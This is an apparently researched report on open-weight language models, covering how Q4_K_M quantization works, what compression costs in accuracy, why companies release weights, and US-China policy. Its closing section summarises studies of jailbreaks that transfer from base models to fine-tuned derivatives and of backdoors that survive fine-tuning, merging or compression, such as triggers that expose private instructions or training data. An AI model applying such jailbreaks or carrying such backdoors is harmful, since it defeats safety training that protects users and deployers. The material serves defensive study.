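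SentinelLABS attributes this pattern to hardware, since a model has to fit in available memory. Memory limits explain why people compress models at all, but several other compression settings would also fit on most of the same machines. Defaults probably explain more of Q4_K_M's lead over those settings than memory limits do.

### How Q4_K_M stores a model

Most of a Q4_K_M file uses a data type called Q4_K, which divides the parameters into blocks of 32. It stores each parameter as a whole number from 0 to 15, which takes four bits. Each block also has a scale (the size of one step) and a minimum, which the runtime uses to rebuild an approximate parameter:

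parameter ≈ minimum + scale × stored number

Suppose the parameters in a block range from −0.75 to 0.75. Sixteen evenly spaced values have 15 steps between them, so the scale is 1.5 / 15 = 0.1. Five of the 32 parameters might then look like this:

| Original | Steps above the minimum | Stored number | Rebuilt | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| −0.32 | 4.3 | 4 | −0.35 | −0.03 |
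| 0.04 | 7.9 | 8 | 0.05 | +0.01 |
| 0.41 | 11.6 | 12 | 0.45 | +0.04 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 15 | 0.75 | 0 |

The error can't exceed half a step, or 0.05. But if the largest parameter were 2.25 instead of 0.75, the step would double to 0.2 and the whole block would be stored less precisely. Small blocks limit this loss because an unusual value affects only the 31 others in its block.

Small blocks take more storage because each needs its own scale and minimum. Storing both as 16-bit numbers would add one bit per parameter. Q4_K halves that overhead by grouping eight blocks into a super-block, which has one 16-bit factor for all its scales and another for all its minimums. Each block then needs only a 6-bit number, from 0 to 63, for its scale and another for its minimum. For example, if the factor for scales is 0.002, the block above stores its scale of 0.1 as 50.

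A super-block of 256 parameters therefore takes up:

- 256 × 4 = 1,024 bits for the parameters
- 8 × (6 + 6) = 96 bits for the scales and minimums
- 2 × 16 = 32 bits for the two shared factors

The total is 1,152 bits, or 4.5 per parameter. Modular's *block_Q4_K*, which documents another company's software for running models, gives the same layout. llama.cpp does slightly better than the hand calculation because, according to Docs.rs' *rlx gguf*, it searches for a good scale for each block instead of using the smallest and largest values.

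The "M" stands for medium and refers to a mixture of data types. According to a note by datatab, who publishes compressed models on Hugging Face, half of the attention.wv and feed_forward.w2 matrices use Q6_K, which takes about 6.6 bits per parameter, and the other matrices use Q4_K. The attention.wv matrices determine what information a model retrieves from earlier text, as *bartowski analysis* explains. The feed_forward.w2 matrices produce the final output of each layer's feed-forward stage. llama.cpp also keeps extra precision in the output layer, which scores the possible next tokens. These exceptions raise the average for Llama 3.1 8B to 4.89 bits per parameter, according to *quantize*, the instructions for llama.cpp's compression tool.

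### What compression costs

The developers of llama.cpp measure the damage mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text. A model that always hesitated between six equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 6, so lower is better. llama.cpp's *Perplexity* gives these results for Llama 3 8B on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Setting | Size (GiB) | Perplexity | Increase over 16-bit weights |
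|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 14.97 | 6.23 | |
| Q8_0 | 7.96 | 6.23 | 0.04% |
| Q6_K | 6.14 | 6.25 | 0.3% |
| Q5_K_M | 5.33 | 6.29 | 0.9% |
| Q4_K_M | 4.58 | 6.41 | 2.8% |
| Q3_K_M | 3.74 | 6.89 | 10.5% |
| Q2_K | 2.96 | 9.75 | 56.5% |

Each step below Q6_K saves about 0.8 GiB, but from Q4_K_M down, each step adds three to six times as much perplexity as the one before. This is similar to what theory predicts, since removing one bit roughly quadruples the average squared rounding error. There is no sudden break in this pattern at four bits. The extra bits in the M mixture seem worthwhile, because Q4_K_M is only 5% larger than Q4_K_S, the "small" mixture, and adds about a third less perplexity.

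Compression can slightly change many of a model's predictions while raising its perplexity only a little. The Q4_K_M copy and the original had the same most likely next token 91.9% of the time, so they differed on about one token in twelve. Many of these differences were probably near ties, where either token would have been reasonable.

Newer models may also be harder to compress. Q4_K_M raised perplexity by 1.4% for Llama 2 7B and twice as much for Llama 3 8B, while Q2_K raised it by 11% for Llama 2 and 56% for Llama 3. Meta trained Llama 3 on much more text, which may have left it less spare capacity. Advice based on Llama 2 could therefore be too optimistic about very small files.

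Perplexity on Wikipedia articles says little about whether a model can still do useful work. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 13 llama.cpp settings and gave every copy the same five tests. These are the scores for four of the settings and the original:

| Test | 16-bit | Q5_K_M | Q4_K_M | Q3_K_M | Q3_K_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 77.6 | 78.5 | 77.4 | 73.2 | 68.3 |
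| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 78.9 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 77.2 | 73.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 63.5 | 62.8 | 62.4 | 62.0 | 59.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 72.5 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 71.9 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 54.8 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| Average | 69.5 | 69.4 | 69.2 | 68.1 | 65.5 |

Q4_K_M lost only 0.3 points on average. The smallest three-bit setting, Q3_K_S, lost 4 points on average and more than 9 in maths, where one wrong step can make the final answer wrong. Scores on HellaSwag and TruthfulQA hardly changed at any setting.

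Small differences in this table mean little. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so its scores have a standard error of about 1.2 points. Kurt warns against reading much into the five-bit copies scoring higher than the original. MMLU has about ten times as many questions, so Q4_K_M's loss of 1.1 points there is more likely to be real.

These results support using Q4_K_M for short questions in English. They are weaker evidence for using it with long documents, programming or agents, whose tasks can involve hundreds of steps. Kurt cites earlier work on reasoning models that found heavy compression especially risky for multi-step problems. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies behaviour that an attacker has designed to appear only after compression. Ordinary tests can also miss such behaviour.

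### How much is due to hardware

Many users don't have enough memory for 16-bit weights. An 8-billion-parameter model doesn't fit on an 8 GB graphics card at 16 bits, and in Q8_0 it leaves almost no room for the text it is processing. Q6_K, Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M all fit. Users can also use the memory saved by compression to run a larger model, since a 14-billion-parameter model in Q4_K_M needs about as much memory as an 8-billion-parameter model in Q8_0.

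A smaller file usually makes text generation faster too, because the computer has to read nearly all the parameters from memory for each new token. In llama.cpp's published measurements for Llama 3.1 8B, Q4_K_M produced 72 tokens a second, compared with 29 for 16-bit weights. Q5_K_M produced 67, so a user would hardly notice the difference between it and Q4_K_M. On the server that Kurt used, which had no graphics card, Q5_K_M was faster than Q4_K_M, at 6.9 tokens a second against 5.1.

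Many people's hardware can handle several reasonable compression settings, but their software often defaults to one. Ollama's *qwen3.5:35b* page shows that the short name for a recent Qwen model points to a Q4_K_M file. On Hugging Face's *Qwen3 4B GGUF*, a page for one uploader's copy of a small Qwen model, the ready-made commands for llama.cpp and Docker both specify Q4_K_M. The llama.cpp instructions also use it as their main example.

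Written advice also favors Q4_K_M. datatab marks it and Q5_K_M as "Recommended", and *Privacy-Preserving Real-Time Vietnamese-English Translation on iOS using Edge AI* (2025), a paper about a translation app for iPhones, calls Q4_K_M "a strong balance" of size and quality. This advice is sensible, but in Kurt's tests the slightly smaller Q4_K_S had almost exactly the same average score. Kurt recommends Q4_K_S as the balanced choice and Q5_0 for people who can spare more memory.

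A technically better format can also fail to spread because popular tools don't support it. ikawrakow, who designed llama.cpp's original K formats, later made one with the same 4.5 bits per parameter as Q4_K. For Llama 3.1 8B, it raised perplexity by 1.77%, compared with 2.9% for Q4_K_S. But it belongs to a separate version of llama.cpp, so a publisher who used it instead of Q4_K_M would lose most of the people who rely on Ollama or LM Studio.

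The scan provides some evidence that defaults play a role. Q4_K_M was the most common format on both large cloud networks and home networks, even though memory is easier to obtain in the cloud. This evidence is limited because many rented servers have little memory, and because the format's share could still differ widely between the two kinds of network, such as 30% of hosts on one and 60% on the other.

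A better test would compare the formats of models of different sizes. A 3-billion-parameter model in Q8_0 needs about 3.2 GB, less than the 4.9 GB that an 8-billion-parameter model needs in Q4_K_M, so a host that runs the larger model could run the smaller one at higher precision. If its copy of the smaller model were also in Q4_K_M, memory would be a poor explanation for the choice of format. SentinelLABS could make this comparison with the model lists it has collected.

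Hardware limits are probably the main reason four-bit copies outnumber 16-bit ones, and defaults are probably the main reason Q4_K_M leads other compressed formats. Defaults may also inflate the four-bit total, since a user with plenty of memory still gets a four-bit file unless they ask for something else. If this is right, Ollama's maintainers could change the most common format within a few years by assigning the short model names to different files. Bringing back 16-bit weights would be harder, because many users' machines wouldn't have enough memory.

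### Formats for Apple machines and servers

SentinelLABS scanned only for Ollama, which mainly runs GGUF files, so its figures can't show how popular GGUF is compared with other formats. On Apple computers, GGUF's main rival is MLX, the format of Apple's machine-learning software. 华尔街见闻 reports that the number of Hugging Face repositories labelled MLX grew by 148% in the first seven months of 2026, while the number labelled GGUF grew by 464%. Better labelling may account for some of that growth.

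A compression format also has to run well on many kinds of processor. IQ4_XS, a llama.cpp format, uses about 4.25 bits per parameter, and its developer tried using even fewer for some of the matrices. Accuracy remained good for the file's size, but the developer abandoned the change. It slowed an Apple M2 Max from 28.8 tokens a second to 21.7, though it made almost no difference on Nvidia graphics cards, according to llama.cpp's *IQ4_XS*.

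On a company server that answers many requests at once, memory traffic matters less and calculation speed matters more, because the server can read each parameter from memory once and use it for every request. Kurt notes that most academic tests cover methods such as GPTQ and AWQ, which typically store weights in four bits, and that industrial tests sometimes use FP8, an 8-bit number format. Newer Nvidia processors can calculate with FP8 numbers directly but have to decode Q4_K first.

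Home and server formats overlap. vLLM can load GGUF files, and Ampere, which makes server processors, recommends a version of Q4_K that stores the same kind of data in a different order. A user on Ampere's forum found it faster than Q4_K_M, in a thread called *New quantization methods for llama.cpp*. OpenAI released most of the parameters of its GPT-OSS models in MXFP4, another four-bit format. When a developer releases a model already compressed, later uploaders have much less to gain by compressing it again.

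### Who makes the compressed copies

Model developers make few of the GGUF files themselves. Of 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, Alibaba's Qwen team published 54, according to The AI Wire's account of Hugging Face's summer survey. Outsiders may account for a smaller share of downloads than of files, since an official file could attract far more people than a typical copy.

Compressing a model takes little effort. Hugging Face hosts a free tool that does it and requires no installation, which helps explain the large number of compressed files. Becoming a regular supplier takes more work, because the uploader has to convert new models quickly, offer many sizes and replace faulty files. TheBloke, an individual, was an early supplier who published compressed copies of a great many models. Current suppliers include bartowski and lmstudio-community.

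Unsloth also publishes versions prepared for fine-tuning, so it can influence what other developers build on as well as what home users run. It offers 25 GGUF versions of Qwen3-8B alone, far more than most people want to choose from, which makes a recommended setting more useful.

Some developers have begun to publish their own GGUF files. Tencent did so for its 299-billion-parameter Hy3 within eleven days of the model's release, according to Hugging Face's *Release Report* (2026). By then, enthusiasts may already have a copy from someone else, as many did with QwQ-32B.

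华尔街见闻 reports that people download GGUF copies of Qwen about 39.6 million times a month, nearly twice as often as those of Gemma and more than five times as often as those of Llama. These figures reflect home use better than Hugging Face's overall download totals, because automated software tests and company servers more often use the original weights. They suggest that Qwen has overtaken Llama on home computers too, although they exclude downloads from Ollama's own catalogue.

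Two Q4_K_M copies of the same model can still contain slightly different numbers. Many uploaders use an importance matrix, a file that records which parameters matter most when the model processes some sample text. The compression program tries to preserve those parameters more accurately, so the result depends on the sample text. In llama.cpp's tests on Llama 3 8B, an importance matrix reduced the perplexity added by Q4_K_M from 0.18 to 0.15. The sample and the test both came from Wikitext, so the benefit may be smaller on other kinds of text.

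The 48% figure therefore overstates how alike the hosts are. A Llama model and a Qwen model in Q4_K_M are rounded by the same method but share no parameters. A fault in the code that reads such files could affect both, but a flaw from one model's training would not affect the other.

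## Why companies release open weights, and what could cut the supply

Few companies can afford to train a model and give it away. The developer pays for training before anybody uses the model, and can rarely charge for downloads because anyone with the file can pass it on at almost no cost. The money has to come from another business, such as cloud computing or chips. Interconnects argues that many people and governments want open models, but that economics alone determines who supplies them.

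### Why popularity doesn't pay for training

Suppose a series of models costs $200 million to train. Customers run the models on rented servers, and all the companies that rent out those servers make a combined profit of $400 million from them. The developer's result depends on how much of this business goes to its own cloud:

developer's gain = total hosting profit × developer's share of hosting − cost of training

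The developer gains $40 million if it has 60% of the hosting business, but loses $160 million on the same models if it has 10%. It breaks even at 50%, so a small lab can have a very popular model and still be unable to pay for the next one.

The actual revenue is small for the amount of use. The Open Source Initiative cites figures from 2026 that give open models 20% of token use but only 4% of revenue, which means that a token from an open model earns about a sixth as much as one from a closed model. Much of that money goes to hosting companies that trained nothing. One of them, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

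Small models are even harder to make money from, because people run them on their own computers and pay no host. A start-up that depends on hosting fees has little reason to train one. This may be why Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu release mostly large models. Alibaba, the only developer with a popular model in every size class, has a cloud business to support the ones that earn little.

### What the developers sell instead

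Alibaba uses open models to attract cloud customers. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reports that companies pay to run Qwen on Alibaba's cloud but generally pay no model fees to run most of its open models in their own data centres. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils New AI Chip, Flagship Model and Rebuilt Cloud Stack* reports that chief executive Eddie Wu expected annual revenue from models and related applications to pass 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in the June quarter. That figure includes applications and closed models, so the open weights' contribution is unknown.

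Nvidia and AMD sell the processors that models run on, and a good free model can increase demand for processors no matter who trained it. This would explain why AMD uploads converted copies of other companies' very large models. Nvidia also trains its own model family, Nemotron. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, notes that Nvidia publishes a good part of Nemotron's training data, which few developers do. If this data helps other companies train models, Nvidia can sell them the processors.

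Meta's main income is from advertising. In a 2024 open letter defending the release of Llama, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company doesn't sell access to models, so giving them away doesn't undercut its revenue. It can undercut the revenue of companies that do sell access. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, compares open models to generic medicines, which force drug companies to lower their prices even if many patients stay with the original brand. Alderson estimates that hosting companies generally charge less than a tenth as much per token for open models as the leading closed labs charge for theirs. Meta benefits indirectly from this pressure on prices, whether or not it supplies the models itself, so it could leave the work to Chinese labs once they were releasing open models.

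A famous open model also helps start-ups raise money. According to Interconnects, Chinese labs need to be seen keeping up with the best closed models to attract investors. In mid-2026, it predicted that these labs could have trouble raising funds before the end of the year. In October, however, DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). Smaller labs may find raising money harder.

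Chinese government policy supports open releases too. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to a joint report by two US congressional committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report says leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state investment funds and subsidised computing. If so, a policy change in Beijing could reduce the supply even while demand grows. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on four Chinese model families, also describes the developers' business strategies as uncertain in the long term.

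### How the supply has shifted

Meta stopped releasing open models for a time and kept the weights of Muse Spark, its successor to the Llama models, private. TNW reported that Meta had released an open model again by late August 2026, and a model called Muse Spark Open now appears in other companies' comparisons. Mozilla also noted a major American lab's return to open weights that summer. Meta's reversal suggests that a company for which open models are a side business can quickly stop or resume releasing them.

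Alibaba has become more selective about what it releases openly. It kept the weights of its best Qwen models closed from late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* (2026). In August 2026 it released the weights of its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, but the downloadable version handles only text and lacks the million-token context window, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026) explains. The licence also requires companies that host the model for others or sell AI assistants for work to negotiate a separate agreement with Alibaba if their revenue exceeds $50 million in any twelve months, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

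TechNode had reported earlier that month that Alibaba wanted a share of the revenue its largest commercial users earn from the model. The terms make economic sense because nearly everyone who uses Qwen3.8-Max will need a hosting company, which Alibaba can charge. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, which take up about 1,440 GB even at 4.8 bits each. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B can run on a home computer, and its permissive Apache 2.0 licence has no such conditions.

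Goldman Sachs expects that other Chinese labs could follow and start charging cloud platforms to host their models, according to *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026). DeepSeek raised prices on its own service on 16 August 2026, and output tokens now cost 2.3 to 4.6 times as much as before. Mozilla calls this the first list-price increase for an open model. Customers can avoid the increase by moving to another host with the same weights, which they couldn't do with a closed model.

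American companies, meanwhile, are releasing more open-weight models. TNW reports that Nvidia describes its releases as an effort to catch up with China. Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house, on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) says it did so because customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them to their own data.

Amazon also has a commercial reason to release Ergo's weights, since few customers could run the model as fast on their own machines as on Amazon's hosting service. Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second on that service, and 2,200 in a limited preview on Amazon's newest chips, according to Millward's *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (2026). Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a report that it's unclear how easily the model will run elsewhere at first,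 because Amazon optimised it for its own chips.

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, too many to run on an ordinary computer. Google's Gemma and OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS model are closer American substitutes for the small Qwen models that most people download. The supply of large open models has therefore become more varied in 2026, but people who need small ones still depend heavily on a few companies.

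### How far open models are behind

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests, and measures how much earlier a closed model first reached each open model's score. The leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

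The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in 2025. Raschka cautions that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

A single number also hides large differences between tasks. These are some of the scores that Amazon published with Ergo:

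| Test | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 77.9 | Claude Fable 5.2, 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work through a command line) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 63.3 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 35.7 | Claude Fable 5.2, 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own test) | Ergo, 20.5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 72.6 |

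Open models are good enough to replace closed ones in much ordinary programming, but not yet in very long tasks. Companies that use a model for customer support or summaries may not need the best one. For them, running a cheap model on their own servers is worth being three months behind the best closed models.

### The American debate over Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that they studied three companies and described what each did with the models.

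Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on servers in the United States. One model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese "model families" that each cost at least $5,000 to run. The committees probably counted successive releases such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 separately, since few developers have families of that size. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

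The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose a programme to build American open-weight models and an "AI bill of materials" that would tell buyers which models a product contains. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts twelve recommendations, none of which is law.

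The chairs' main argument is a comparison with Huawei, whose cheap equipment American phone companies bought despite official warnings. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs think models could be even harder to remove, because a company can rename a model and build it into other products. Mark Montgomery, a security expert whom Smalley quotes, adds that businesses choosing on upfront cost will always neglect security.

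DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but said it could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. The committees also accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with a Chinese developer or paid one, so a Chinese developer has little commercial leverage over them, though a flaw in the weights could still affect them.

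The chairs also stress hacking, citing an American lab's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They conclude that officials can no longer assume a six-month lead in this field. Barry tested the same family on a wider set of tasks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and still found a lead of six to seven months.

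Critics say restrictions would cost American businesses money. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes Chinese industry experts who call the investigation politically driven and warn of higher prices for American consumers. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the matter, but the House report itself concludes that the United States lacks a competitive open alternative at the price buyers want. Ergo, released eleven days later, weakens that conclusion for large models, because it cost about 10% less per task than Kimi K3.1 Pro in Amazon's own test.

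A wider ban would also be hard to enforce. Interconnects argues that another country could train and release a similar model, and American users would still get it, with less oversight. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. However, OODA Loop's *China’s ‘AI for All’ Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has raised the possibility of sanctions on foreign models that copy American ones.

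Restrictions could also change how concentrated deployment is. Suppose half of a group of companies now use Qwen. The group's models would become more varied if those companies moved to several American families, but would stay as concentrated as before if they all moved to Ergo. The chairs' proposals mainly address where models come from, so they would reduce the risk of shared flaws only if buyers happened to choose different replacements.

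### Controls on exports and chips

China could also cut the supply. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports.

The exemption would protect the Qwen and DeepSeek weights that people already have, which no government could retrieve anyway. Future models would have less protection, because a model isn't public until its developer releases it. If that first release needs a licence, even a simplified one, officials could delay or refuse it. The commerce ministry has said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, so this may never happen. But one decision in Beijing could affect both Alibaba and DeepSeek,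 which lead most counts of open-weight use.

American chip controls affect the same developers less directly. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese labs had used overseas data centres to access Nvidia chips they couldn't import. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources quoted by The Business Times.

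Under Raschka's method, if a model is 64 days behind at release and its successor arrives six months later, the gap grows to about eight months just before the successor comes out. If the successor takes a year, the gap grows to fourteen months. Releases from other developers could fill part of the wait, but several of those developers depend on the same chips.

Supporters of chip controls see this delay as the purpose. One drawback for the United States is that shortages push Chinese labs to make models that need less hardware. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, describes a preview of Alibaba's next design and connects it to the export controls. The design uses only 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters for each token and suits processors with little memory. Such models also appeal to users elsewhere who can't afford the best chips,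 so the controls may help Qwen spread.

### If a leading family stops

If Alibaba stopped releasing Qwen models tomorrow, every existing copy would keep working, whereas the developer of a closed model can switch it off for everyone. The effects of ending Qwen releases would come slowly, and some users wouldn't notice them for years.

If Alibaba stopped releasing weights, users would first lose its corrections. At present Alibaba can respond to a flaw by releasing a better version and telling users to switch. Without Alibaba, outsiders could fix a newly discovered flaw through further training at modest cost, but the users of thousands of derivatives would need to hear about the fix and apply it. Training a new generation would be much harder for outsiders, so the family would fall further behind with each competitor's release.

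Software support would fade later. The maintainers of llama.cpp and vLLM have limited time and tend to spend it on models that people are adopting. Code for an old design usually keeps working, especially if newer families share it. But if a later version of the runtime drops or breaks support for an old model, its users have to either replace the model or stay on an old version without security updates.

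Llama is the closest real example of an abandoned model family. It kept many users after Meta had largely stopped updating it and most new projects had gone to Qwen. So the people who might fix an abandoned family's problems can stop working on it long before its users stop using it.

The effect on concentration depends on where the users go. Take the imaginary population from the first section, in which the largest family has 50% of copies and the second-largest 20%. Suppose the largest family stops:

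| What its users do | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so shares stay the same | 0.302 | 3.3 |
| Half stay and half spread over the other families in proportion to size | 0.180 | 5.6 |
| All spread over the other families in proportion to size | 0.208 | 4.8 |
| All move to the second-largest family | 0.502 | 2.0 |

In the second row, which looks the most diverse, a quarter of the copies have no developer maintaining them. The last row is the worst for shared failures. It is also fairly realistic, because many users can switch easily and consult the same rankings.

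### Dependence on Hugging Face

Nearly all these families also rely on Hugging Face to distribute their files, so a failure there would affect them all at once. Models already on people's computers would keep running, but new downloads would fail within minutes, as would any automated system that downloads a model each time it starts.

Such a failure would be easier to repair than the loss of a developer. Many people have copies of the popular weights and could upload them elsewhere. Alibaba's ModelScope and Ollama's catalogue already distribute many of the same models. Hosting a copy also costs far less than training a replacement. Less popular derivatives might disappear for good if Hugging Face had the only public copy.

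The records of which model came from which would be harder to rebuild. Copies on other sites may lack the tags that name their base models, so a company trying to find every derivative of a flawed Qwen model would have lost its best list. Users would also need to check that files from unfamiliar sites were genuine. Companies can prepare for this cheaply by keeping the weights they use on their own servers, with a hash of each file and the name of its base model.

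## Experiments on weaknesses passed from a base model to its derivatives

Experiments show that a derivative can inherit weaknesses from its base model. Fine-tuning often reduces these weaknesses but doesn't reliably remove them. Some attacks also work on unrelated model families, so a shared base doesn't fully explain why the same attack works on several models.

### Prompts that get past safety training

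A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether derivatives inherit their base model's vulnerability to jailbreaks. They fine-tuned each of eight chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on five ordinary tasks, such as programming and school maths. Then they searched for jailbreaks without using the derivative they were targeting. An attacker who knows which open model a company started from could do the same without querying the company's system.

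The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests for which a jailbreak worked, averaged over the five derivatives of each base model:

| Base model | Standard search on the derivative itself | Standard search on its base | Standard search on two 7B Llama 2 models | New search on its base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4 | 24.4 | 40.2 | 69.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 62.6 |
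| Llama 3 8B | 34.8 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0 | 30.0 | 2.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 67.2 |

With the standard search, an attacker who had only the base model lost about half to two thirds of the success rate, so fine-tuning gave some protection. Tan and colleagues designed a new search to find jailbreaks that survive fine-tuning, and it more than made up for the loss.

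A family name is a poor guide to this weakness, as the fourth column shows. Jailbreaks built on 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models worked on 40.2% of requests to derivatives of Llama 2 7B, but on only 0.6% for Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained separately. Even derivatives of unrelated models from DeepSeek (19.0%) and the Chinese company Baichuan (21.8%) were more vulnerable than Llama 2 13B. For this attack, shared parameters mattered more than a shared developer. A family's share of downloads can therefore greatly overstate how many copies one such jailbreak would affect.

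Jailbreaks found by the new search transferred between model families much more easily. Those built on one base often worked on more than 60% of requests to derivatives of another, although they usually worked best on derivatives of the same base. In one exception, jailbreaks built on Qwen 7B worked better on DeepSeek's derivatives than on Qwen's own. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) also found partial transfer between open models, often stronger in one direction than in the other.

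Further changes to the derivatives made little difference. Extra training on human preferences lowered the new search's success rate from 62–83% to 54–76%, and compression to eight or four bits hardly changed it. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found a similar pattern in image models. In more than 20,000 comparisons, attackers who had only the public base model did nearly as well as those with full access to the derivative.

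Several of the chat models that Tan and colleagues tested are now old, and newer safety training may be more robust. Their small size matters less, since most language-model downloads are of small models.

### Why unrelated models can share a weakness

A language model converts each prompt into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, before it produces an answer. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) examines whether models with similar representations are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. The study used 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters.

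To measure similarity, the researchers gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly, then compared the lists from two models. If the two lists shared 50 prompts, there were 150 different prompts across both, so the similarity was 50 / 150, or about 0.33.

They then tried 10,329 adversarial prompts on every model. Whenever two models had very similar representations, a prompt that worked well on one was likely to work on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many weaknesses, so choosing a model with different representations doesn't guarantee protection.

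This correlation alone can't show that similarity causes transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore took three pairs of models from different families and made each pair more alike by training one model on the other family's answers to harmless requests. The trained model's representations moved closer to the other model's, and jailbreaks developed on the trained model became more effective against the other.

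Distillation can give two models the same weakness even if they share no parameters. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B might share some weaknesses with both DeepSeek's R1 and Qwen.

### Planted behaviour after fine-tuning and merging

A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only under a particular condition, called the trigger. A company that builds on a base model with a backdoor may not know what to look for.

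*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that made a model reveal its private instructions when the input reached a certain length. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a version built on a clean base, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

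*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested a backdoor that lasted even better, one that lets an attacker extract the data a company used for fine-tuning. The attacker recovered more of the data when the model had trained on it ten times than when it had trained on it once. Longer training also makes a model memorise more, so the backdoor may not have grown stronger, but it clearly hadn't faded. According to the paper, training on the company's own examples barely affects the backdoor because its trigger looks nothing like them.

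*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) demonstrates that an attacker can also choose a backdoor trigger that ordinary training tends to reinforce. Training methods that help a model keep its old skills while it learns new ones also helped preserve the backdoor.

Some planted behaviour stays hidden until someone changes the model. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) altered Llama-3.1-8B to behave harmfully after being merged with another model. Before any merge, the altered model passed the safety test every time, and after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples it failed 0.83% of the time. After 8-bit compression, it failed 91.67% of the time with the backdoor trigger and 72.5% without it. Compression had evidently weakened the model's ordinary safety training too, so the trigger accounts for only about 19 percentage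 points of the failure rate.

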